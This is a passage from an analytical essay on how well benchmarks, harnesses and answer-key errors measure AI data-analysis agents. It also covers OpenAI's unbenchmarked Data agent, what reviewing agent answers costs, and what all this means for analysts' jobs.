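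Annotation errors lowered the scores of most of the 16 systems in the same audit, although Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that such errors inflate scores. But four systems scored lower after the corrections, including the two that had ranked first and second. A system can benefit from a faulty answer key by making the same mistakes as the annotators. SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%, lost marks on two questions because, like the annotators, it had failed to count each item only once.

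The corrections also changed the ranking. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, although the uncorrected sample's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the full set's. A correlation based on 16 systems and 100 questions is imprecise, and systems at the top of any list tend to slip when retested. Even so, a buyer who picked the leader on the original questions would have chosen the system that came seventh on the corrected ones.

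### Right answers marked wrong

A scoring program can reject a correct answer even when the reference is also correct. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, give an example from DA-Code, the benchmark of data files that an agent must explore, clean or model. The task asks for average purchases by type of phone and gender but doesn't say how to round them. The agent reported 400.75 for one group, while the reference had 400.7475035663338. An exact comparison fails, but one that allows for rounding passes:

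```python
400.75 == 400.7475035663338                             # False
math.isclose(400.75, 400.7475035663338, abs_tol=0.005)  # True
```

Pisupati and colleagues needed reliable tasks for a study of automated graders. They kept the two parts of DA-Code that seemed most consistent, ran two strong models on them, and discarded every task that the models solved in fewer than half of their attempts. That left 50 tasks. As the researchers acknowledge, this method removes hard tasks along with broken ones. A high score on the remaining tasks would therefore be weak evidence of skill at difficult analysis.

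Comparing the text of two queries is even stricter than comparing their results, because a question can have many correct queries. On Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0, *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) found that relying on a single reference query wrongly rejected about 4.8% of predictions. Comparing results wrongly rejected only 0.8%, but it wrongly accepted 4.4%, because an incorrect query can return the correct result by coincidence.

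Sometimes a task's instructions contradict its scoring program. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such conflicts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data tasks that experts had already reviewed. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the instructions specify `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another task requires drugs to be written in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the scoring program searches for the name "Foscarnet".

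Tu and colleagues suspect that benchmark authors get attached to their own solutions and stop noticing which choices they left out of the instructions. When experts re-reviewed 50 tasks from BixBench, the biology benchmark, they revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such faults lower scores on a benchmark of data pipelines. An agent has to load raw data into a warehouse and transform them into 203 specified tables. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent got two tables right. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness, it got 46 right (22.7%). After the researchers corrected the benchmark, the same set-up got 66 right (32.5%).

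Zanoli and colleagues found at least one benchmark fault in 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks they audited, but the benchmark was at fault for only 33% of the 660 mismatched columns. A table passes only if all its columns match, so most tables still failed because of the agent's own mistakes. The newer model raised the score by about 22 points, and correcting the benchmark raised it by about 10, so relying on the older model's score understated what agents could do by more than the faults did.

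### The same model in five harnesses

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness matters. Its 410 tasks cover finance, the economy and healthcare. A typical task comes with about 20 files, which can include spreadsheets, databases, long PDFs and videos, in a mixture of Chinese and English. In one task, the agent must find investment funds that beat their category average and also triggered a warning. The rule for the warning is in a video, the averages are in a PDF and the funds' daily values are in a database.

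The agent has to return a complete table. Column names and column order don't matter, but one missing or extra row or column makes the answer wrong. In the researchers' own simple harness, Grok 4.5 scored highest at 66.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%. MiniMax M3 came last of six models with 28.5%.

They then ran one of the middling models, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Accuracy |
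|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | 190 | 46.3% |
| Claude Code | 183 | 44.6% |
| DataSpace's own | 161 | 39.3% |
| Codex | 143 | 34.9% |
| Smolagents | 127 | 31.0% |

The 15-point spread is far too large to be chance, and it is large enough to change a ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32.9% in DataSpace's own harness, which is lower than MiMo-V2.5's score in four of the five harnesses but higher than its score in the fifth, Smolagents.

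The spread across the six models was 38 points, about two and a half times the spread across harnesses. Shi and colleagues found a ratio of about five. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, partly because DataSpace tested harnesses with only one model, and the best harness may differ between models. For example, Codex did poorly with MiMo-V2.5 but produced the best result on DAB with GPT-5.5.

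On DAB, each of the three main models ran in a different harness, so Codex may account for some of GPT-5.5's lead. When Ma and colleagues ran three models in one shared harness on the 54 cheapest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 60%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 55% and GPT-5.2 with 29%. This shows that the order in DAB's main results doesn't reflect the models alone, though we can't tell how much Codex helped GPT-5.5 because the shared-harness test used an older OpenAI model.

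Strict scoring also lowered DataSpace's scores. When Li, Luo and colleagues examined 136 of Grok 4.5's failures, they found that in 60 the agent had obtained the result it needed but added or omitted columns. If all 60 had passed, Grok 4.5 would have scored 81%. Whether each should have passed depends on the error, because a manager can ignore an extra column, but a missing one may be the figure they asked for. DAB's more lenient scoring biases its scores upward.

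### What the competition entries had in common

DataSpace was also the official test for the KDD Cup 2026, a competition for data agents. In *A Design Space for Data Agents*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), who helped organise the competition, examined the code of the ten highest-ranked entries. All ten turned the contents of documents or videos into structured data before using that data in calculations. Seven also checked the extracted content, for example by counting rows to see whether anything was missing.

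The teams also had to decide when to stop. Nine of the ten limited the number of attempts to correct an answer. The second-place entry looked for four matching answers to a question but stopped after ten attempts. The fifth-place entry timed its first pass through the tasks to estimate whether it had time for another, and reserved 420 seconds for choosing the final answers.

Six entries reused prepared data from one attempt in the next. This saves time, but an error in the shared data can produce the same wrong answer every time. Repeated votes can also share an error. The winning entry voted five times on which tables it needed. In five of 33 sampled tasks, it left out a table that a reference program had used, and in two of those five, the table received no votes.

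It is harder to tell which of these features helped. Li, Liang and colleagues didn't compare the top ten with weaker entries, which may have had many of the same features. The teams' systems also differed in many ways at once. The organisers therefore call for experiments that keep the model, tasks and budget fixed and change only the harness.

### Training aimed at the test

Nie and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They started with some questions from QRData and DABstep and had agents explore the data, invent new questions and solve them. An automatic check for quality and variety left 2,000 worked examples for training. The table shows the model's scores before and after this training, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

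| Test | Seeded the training? | Before | After | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep, hard tasks | yes | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| DABstep, easy tasks | yes | 58.3% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| QRData | yes | 45.3% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| DAEval | no | 64.5% | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| DSBio | no | 6.7% | 21.1% | 36.7% |

On DABstep's hard tasks, the small model went from 11 correct answers to 125, five more than Claude Sonnet 4.

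Some of the improvement is real skill. The model did better on both DAEval and DSBio's biology tasks, although its training examples included no questions from either. It also learned to work in more and smaller steps, which should help with almost any data.

But general skill probably doesn't explain most of the jump on DABstep. Datamind-7B, another small model trained for data analysis, scored 85.8% on DAEval, almost the same as the trained Qwen model, but only 2.4% on DABstep's hard tasks. A different data-analysis model, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 3.4%. If general training were enough, at least one of these models should have done much better.

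DABstep is also unusually easy to train for, because its hard tasks are variations on only 23 questions. An invented training question about another merchant or month can therefore closely resemble a real test question, even though Nie and colleagues filtered out simple rewordings. A model trained to handle blank conditions in the fee rules will avoid one of the most common mistakes throughout the test.

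A model that had learned the payments company's rulebook would be useful to that company, especially if the model was cheap. For anyone else, this model's 33% doesn't mean the same thing as Claude Sonnet 4's 32%, which was achieved without Nie and colleagues' training examples. A better test of skill would be to write a rulebook with different rules, keep it out of the training data, and see how much of the improvement remained.

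### How large is the gap really?

These problems don't cancel out neatly because they affect different benchmarks. Shortcuts matter most for short questions with easily guessed answers, and strict scoring matters most when the answer is a long table. The effects also overlap; for example, a better harness might stop an agent from adding unwanted columns.

GPT-5.5 scored 57% on DAB, 38 points below the 95% that leading models get on HumanEval. As a rough estimate, if a corrected answer key added 10 points, as on the pipeline benchmark, and a better harness added 15, the full spread on DataSpace, GPT-5.5 would score 82%, leaving about a third of the gap. These assumptions are generous, since DAB's scoring is already lenient and GPT-5.5 ran in its own developer's harness.

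The best early score on DABstep's hard tasks would rise from 14.6% to only about 40% with the same adjustments. DABstep's answer key probably needs little correction, because Ye checked part of it and found no errors. The drop from programming tests to harder data analysis is therefore real, but its size is uncertain by tens of points. A difference of five or ten points between two systems is weak evidence that one is better unless somebody has checked the answer key and both systems ran in comparable harnesses.

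The calculation also assumes that a good analyst would score close to 100%. If 15% of a good analyst's answers would be marked wrong because they don't match the official ones, the realistic maximum is 85%, and a model that scores 66% has a gap of 19 points rather than 34. Finding that maximum requires a human score, which few data benchmarks have. DABstep has one for its easy tasks but not for its hard ones, and DAB has none. Two experts solved each DataSpace task without seeing the answer before the task was accepted, but the published comparison includes only models and harnesses.

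Human scores, where they exist, can change how good a model's score looks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82% on KramaBench, which is above the human score. By contrast, Nie and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 submitted a valid entry in 86% of recent, difficult Kaggle prediction contests but beat the median competitor in only 14%. The competitors often had months to improve their entries, however, so this isn't an equal contest.

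Errors in the answer key can also distort human scores. Experts reportedly scored 93% on BIRD when they had the background notes, which is surprising if about half the questions contain errors. Some of those errors don't affect the result. Some of the notes were also wrong, so experts who followed them would have made the same mistakes as the key.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) uses a better design, giving ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same detailed instructions that teams of statisticians received in a 2016 competition on causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect. Each team had to write one program that could analyse 7,700 datasets, all with the same 58 background variables from a real study. The organisers never released the teams' code, so the model is less likely to have seen a solution in training.

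## What follows for claims that models can automate analysts?

People who say that models can automate analysts may mean that a model can do some of an analyst's tasks, that it can do them without anyone reviewing the answers, or that a company no longer needs the analyst. Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims may do little to support another.

In the online shop, a model may well get the average order value right most months. The manager can stop checking the figure only if wrong answers are very rare, do little harm or are easy to spot. To do without an analyst, the shop would also need someone else to decide whether refunds count, notice that an export is missing a week of orders, and take responsibility for the figure if it is wrong.

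| Claim | Evidence it needs | What bears on it so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do some analysis tasks | correct answers to realistic questions | DABstep, DAB, KramaBench, Plotly's exam |
| It can do them without review | how often it is wrong on the user's own questions, how much the errors matter and whether it flags them | repeated attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, audits of silent errors |
| It can replace the analyst | what happens to the whole job once a company uses the model | deployments and employment data, but hardly any benchmarks |

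Models can do some of an analyst's tasks. Several have perfect scores on Plotly's exam, and the best do well on whole student projects. Hughes and Alexander compared the models they tested with a mark of 80%, the line between a B+ and an A− in the course the projects came from. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-5.2 averaged 82%, while the older GPT-4o scored 32%.

Hughes and Alexander conclude that such models could approximate entry-level data scientists on routine tasks, but that people need to verify the work. The researchers also helped the models by splitting each project into separate requests and offering a few datasets to choose from, which settled part of the framing in advance.

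The evidence that models can work without review is much weaker. The leading model on AA-AnalystAgent answered only 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Testini and colleagues found that most evaluations test either an assistant that carries out a person's instructions or an agent that works entirely alone, so benchmarks provide little evidence about cases where a model does most of the work and an analyst guides it.

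### A product without a published accuracy figure

OpenAI launched a Data agent on 10 September 2026 as part of ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. The agent connects to a company's databases and documents, investigates questions such as why sales slowed, and builds dashboards. Users don't need to write queries. If the company has a semantic layer or other written definitions of its metrics, the agent uses them.

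OpenAI's case rests mainly on how many people use data agents. Its *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's product team and over two thirds of its go-to-market organization, which covers work such as sales, use these agents to analyse company data themselves. Early customers included NTT Data and Thermo Fisher. Yuji Shono, head of NTT Data's AI office, says many people there who aren't engineers have built and updated their own dashboards.

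The product grew out of an internal tool. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, where finding the right table could be one of the slowest parts of an analysis. It reports that the agent cut the time needed to answer a question from days to minutes. VentureBeat reported that the agent serves 4,000 employees.

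This is good evidence that the agent is useful, because employees who kept getting obviously bad answers would probably have gone back to asking the data team. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because employees may not notice an error that produces a plausible answer. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that faulty joins, misplaced filters and mishandled blanks can silently invalidate a result.

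OpenAI measures accuracy internally. Staff write a question and the correct SQL for it, the agent writes its own query, and a grader compares the two queries and their results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. But OpenAI has published no scores from these tests or for the product.

Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, considers the omission a gap that buyers should weigh. Arpan Shah, who runs OpenAI's enterprise technology business, told Kerner that the company checks that the product matches its internal data tools. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified that comparison, and buyers can learn little from it unless they know how accurate the internal tools are.

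The results that the rival, Databricks, published in the same week have a similar limitation. They show that its system matched the answer quality of three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, at more than twice the speed. A buyer can't tell from this comparison how often any of these systems is right, let alone on the buyer's own tables.

In OpenAI's defence, a single accuracy figure could mislead, because accuracy depends so much on what a company has written down. OpenAI says its data team made wide use possible by agreeing on shared definitions, setting access rules and protecting sensitive data. Its internal agent also has experts' descriptions of the tables, the code that produces them, company documents and a memory of earlier corrections.

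That preparation can decide whether an answer is right. When an employee asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun in November. An agent with only the usage table would have seen what looked like a real dip and might have tried to explain it. A new customer with poor documentation shouldn't expect the same result.

OpenAI could still publish its internal scores with a description of the questions and the documentation behind them. Buyers could then compare their own situation with OpenAI's.

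Some of the agent's design features make its answers easier to review. If a question is unclear, the internal version prompts the user to clarify it. If nobody replies, it may use a default, such as the last seven or 30 days, and it lists its assumptions next to the answer with links to the query results. A manager who wanted the whole quarter can then quickly see that the answer covers only the last seven days.

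The people who gain most from asking questions in plain language often can't read the resulting query, so they are the least able to find a mistake in it, such as a bad join.

### A leaderboard score and a company's own tables

In InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026) ("From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis"), a team describes what happened when it relied on benchmark scores. The account comes from the software conference QCon, and the Chinese site Huxiu republished it. In 2024 the team began work on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. The team was confident because the best systems then scored 85% to 91% on the Spider benchmark, close to human annotators.

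One demonstration, built in less than a week, indexed about a million tables, picked those whose descriptions most resembled the question, and had a language model write the SQL in one step. On a simplified internal test, only 50% to 60% of the queries were valid SQL, and fewer than 40% gave the right result.

The system also had trouble finding the right table, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 56%. This measure gives each search a score of 1 if the right table is listed first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. A system that always listed the right table second would score 50%.

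This is one team's account of 2024 systems, and its test had fifty-odd questions. With so few questions, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 54%, still far below 85%. The demonstration was also much simpler than the systems at the top of the leaderboard, so unfamiliar data can't be the whole reason for the gap.

Today's models would almost certainly write valid SQL more often, but choosing among similar tables may be a more lasting problem. The team found that many tables in its warehouse differed only slightly, and in 2026 an OpenAI employee complained of the same problem, where some tables include logged-out users and others don't.

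The team's later fixes put people back into the process. The agent now asks the user to confirm the business area and then the tables before it writes anything. If several definitions of gross merchandise value (the total value of goods sold) fit the question, it asks which one to use.

For complicated metrics, the team added a semantic layer, so the language model only has to name the metric, period and region. Another agent drafts new definitions, but a data expert must approve them before the system uses them, and users' complaints go back to the experts. The team compares the system to an intern who needs continual coaching.

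Analysts at this company therefore spend some of their time writing and correcting definitions so that other people can get figures without asking an analyst. The company could eventually need fewer analysts, or people could ask many more questions. Its dashboards have more than 20,000 users a month, and fewer than 10% of them can build reports, so many questions may be waiting because nobody has had time to answer them.

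### Tests of paid and professional work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test because it uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in 13 months is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that models can't do something.

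These scores, though, combine data analysis with video animation, architecture and game development projects. An agent could do much better or worse on the data projects than overall. Each project also starts with a client's written brief and the necessary files, so somebody has already decided what to ask for and what to supply.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers salaried work. Its 1,320 tasks came from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on 70.9% of them.

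The occupations include financial and investment analysts, and accountants and auditors, but not data scientists. High scores are therefore encouraging for related work but are weaker evidence about data science itself. A grader who compares two reports may also prefer the clearer one without recalculating its totals, and so miss a silent error. This weakness in the method matters more for data work than for most other work.

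### What checking costs

If an agent answers 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, 100 of its answers are wrong, and nothing marks which ones. The time the agent saves depends on how quickly a reviewer can find them.

Let a be the time an analyst needs to answer a question by hand, c the time to check one of the agent's answers, and p the agent's accuracy. If the reviewer checks everything, catches every error and redoes the wrong answers by hand, then

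$$\text{time saved per question} = a - \big(c + (1-p)\,a\big) = pa - c$$

If an analyst takes an hour to answer a question by hand and ten minutes to check the agent's answer, the agent saves an average of 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 minutes per question, or about 733 hours over the 1,000 questions. If each check takes 54 minutes, the agent saves no time. If the only way to check an answer is to repeat the hour-long analysis, the company loses 100 hours by using the agent.

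Looking up a total in the accounts takes a minute, but confirming that a query used the right table and joined it correctly can take nearly as long as writing the query. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore save very different amounts of time, depending on how long their work takes to check.

In GDPval, experts took about 400 minutes on average to do a task and about 110 to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's work matched or beat the expert's about 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, a task takes about 110 + 0.61 × 400 = 354 minutes, which is only 1.1 times as fast as working without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues put the speed-up at about 90 times if nobody reviews the model's work.

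Better models save more time, but the time spent on review limits the gain. At 80%, the same calculation gives 190 minutes, a bit more than twice as fast. Even with a perfect model, the work would be less than four times as fast if an expert still spent 110 minutes reviewing each answer. Any further saving would have to come from checking answers faster or skipping some checks.

Skipping the checks may make sense when errors cost little. In the example with ten-minute checks, reviewing and redoing the work takes 267 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $16,000, or $160 for each of the 100 errors found. Full review is worth paying for if the average error would cost the company more than $160. An error in an internal slide that nobody acts on may cost less than that, while an error in a price change or a regulatory filing could easily cost more.

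Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every answer, but it only shows roughly how accurate the agent is. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 1,000 answers and finds ten mistakes, about 90 wrong answers remain in use among the 900 unchecked ones.

An agent that flagged its own doubtful answers would be more useful. If it flagged 200 answers, including 80 of the 100 errors, a reviewer could check only those 200 in a fifth of the checking time, but 20 wrong answers would stay in use. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that attach a confidence score to what the agent has inferred about the data, so that it can treat weak assumptions with care in later steps. They also recommend routine checks at key steps, since an error is easier to trace before other results depend on it.

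But flags help only if they mark the answers that need checking, and DS-STAR's built-in check missed many silent errors. Zhou and colleagues list missing clarification and the lack of a shared collection of checks and repairs among the field's open problems.

### How well people work with the answers

The calculation assumes a reviewer who catches every error. An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), casts doubt on this assumption. One task was to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The notes contained details that changed what the figures implied.

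About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with only 60% to 70% of those who could use GPT-4. Both groups had the same notes, but many of the consultants with GPT-4 ended up with a wrong answer that sounded convincing.

On other tasks in the same experiment, such as developing ideas for a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better. But they couldn't easily tell which tasks GPT-4 would help with. A current model might well get the brand question right, but its users would still have trouble telling which other questions it gets wrong.

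A later experiment at the same firm found a large benefit from ChatGPT on a routine data task. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), Wiles and colleagues asked consultants who weren't data scientists to clean and merge data with Python. Those who used ChatGPT reached 86% of the score of the firm's data scientists, 49 percentage points more than those who didn't.

The experiments' results are compatible because they tested different skills. Cleaning and merging tables to a clear specification is close to what programming tests measure, while the brand question required noticing that the spreadsheet alone wasn't enough to answer it. But both studies gave consultants short tasks. Following professional analysts through months of their own work would better test how much time they save and how many errors they let through.

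### Does the job disappear?

OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT Work for data teams* (2026) describes a data team's work as checking that data are complete and current, reconciling conflicting sources, and explaining what the evidence does and doesn't support. Benchmarks test some of this, such as finding conflicts between files. They rarely test whether an agent would notice that it was asked the wrong question, and no benchmark can test who is held responsible for an incorrect figure.

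Analysts' jobs may not be safe even while models still fail tests of all this. Testini and colleagues point out that most evaluations assume a machine will do the job the way a person does. They borrow a comparison with lamplighters, whose job was automated by electric street lights that made climbing lampposts unnecessary, rather than by robots that could climb them.

Some of an analyst's work could become unnecessary. People draw charts to explore data partly because they can't take in a large table, but a model may be able to read the table directly. A company could require every system to record refunds and test accounts the same way, which would remove the need for much of the data cleaning. A benchmark that scores a model's charts or data cleaning would not measure either change.

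Employment figures also don't establish whether models can automate analysts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with AI taking over routine junior work, but the figure covers many occupations. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so there may be other causes.

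The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that employment of data scientists would grow by 34% between 2024 and 2034, much faster than for most occupations. Agents have improved a great deal since that projection.

The case for rapid automation is strongest for routine questions with settled definitions. Models now answer nearly all of Plotly's questions of this kind, and OpenAI's employees reportedly get many of their own figures without the data team. Shah told Kerner that a year earlier, only a very small fraction of the company could do this. Analysts who spend most of the week on such requests have good reason to expect their jobs to change.

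The main argument against replacing analysts altogether is that nobody has shown that a model can frame a company's questions, judge its data and keep its definitions consistent for a year without an analyst. Data teams supported the successful deployments described so far.

### What to ask for

A buyer should test an agent on the company's own data, with questions that employees have asked in their work. Two analysts should work out the answers separately and settle any differences before the test, since faulty answer keys are common even in published benchmarks. Some questions should be ambiguous or impossible to answer from the data, to test whether the agent asks for help or makes up an answer. The vendor shouldn't see the questions in advance.

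Fifty questions are too few for most purposes. If an agent gets 45 of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 90 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. Even an agent that makes no mistakes on 100 questions could have a true error rate of 3%.

The test should use the same harness, documentation and permissions that employees will have, because a different harness can change a score by 15 points. The buyer should also ask the agent each question several times and check the answers against the key, even when they are all the same.

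The buyer should then put a cost on each error. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 100 questions right, and its ten mistakes are extra columns and rounding that cost $20 each to fix. Another gets 97 right, but in the other three it counts refunds as sales, and each time the company orders $5,000 of stock it doesn't need. The second agent's errors cost $15,000 and the first's cost $200, even though the second is more accurate.

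A human baseline shows whether an agent's error rate is higher than that of the company's analysts. If the analysts get 88% of the same questions right under normal time pressure, they make 120 errors per 1,000 questions, while an agent with 90% accuracy makes 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kinds of error and on whether the analysts would have known which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

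Policymakers who want to know what will happen to analysts' jobs need different figures, which few companies publish. The most useful would be the hours of human work behind each answer, including review and the upkeep of definitions, recorded before and after a company adopts an agent. Policymakers should compare those hours with the number of questions answered and the number of analysts hired. If a vendor advertises analysis without review, policymakers can ask for the error rate on questions its developers had never seen, the number of questions in the test, and who wrote the answer key.
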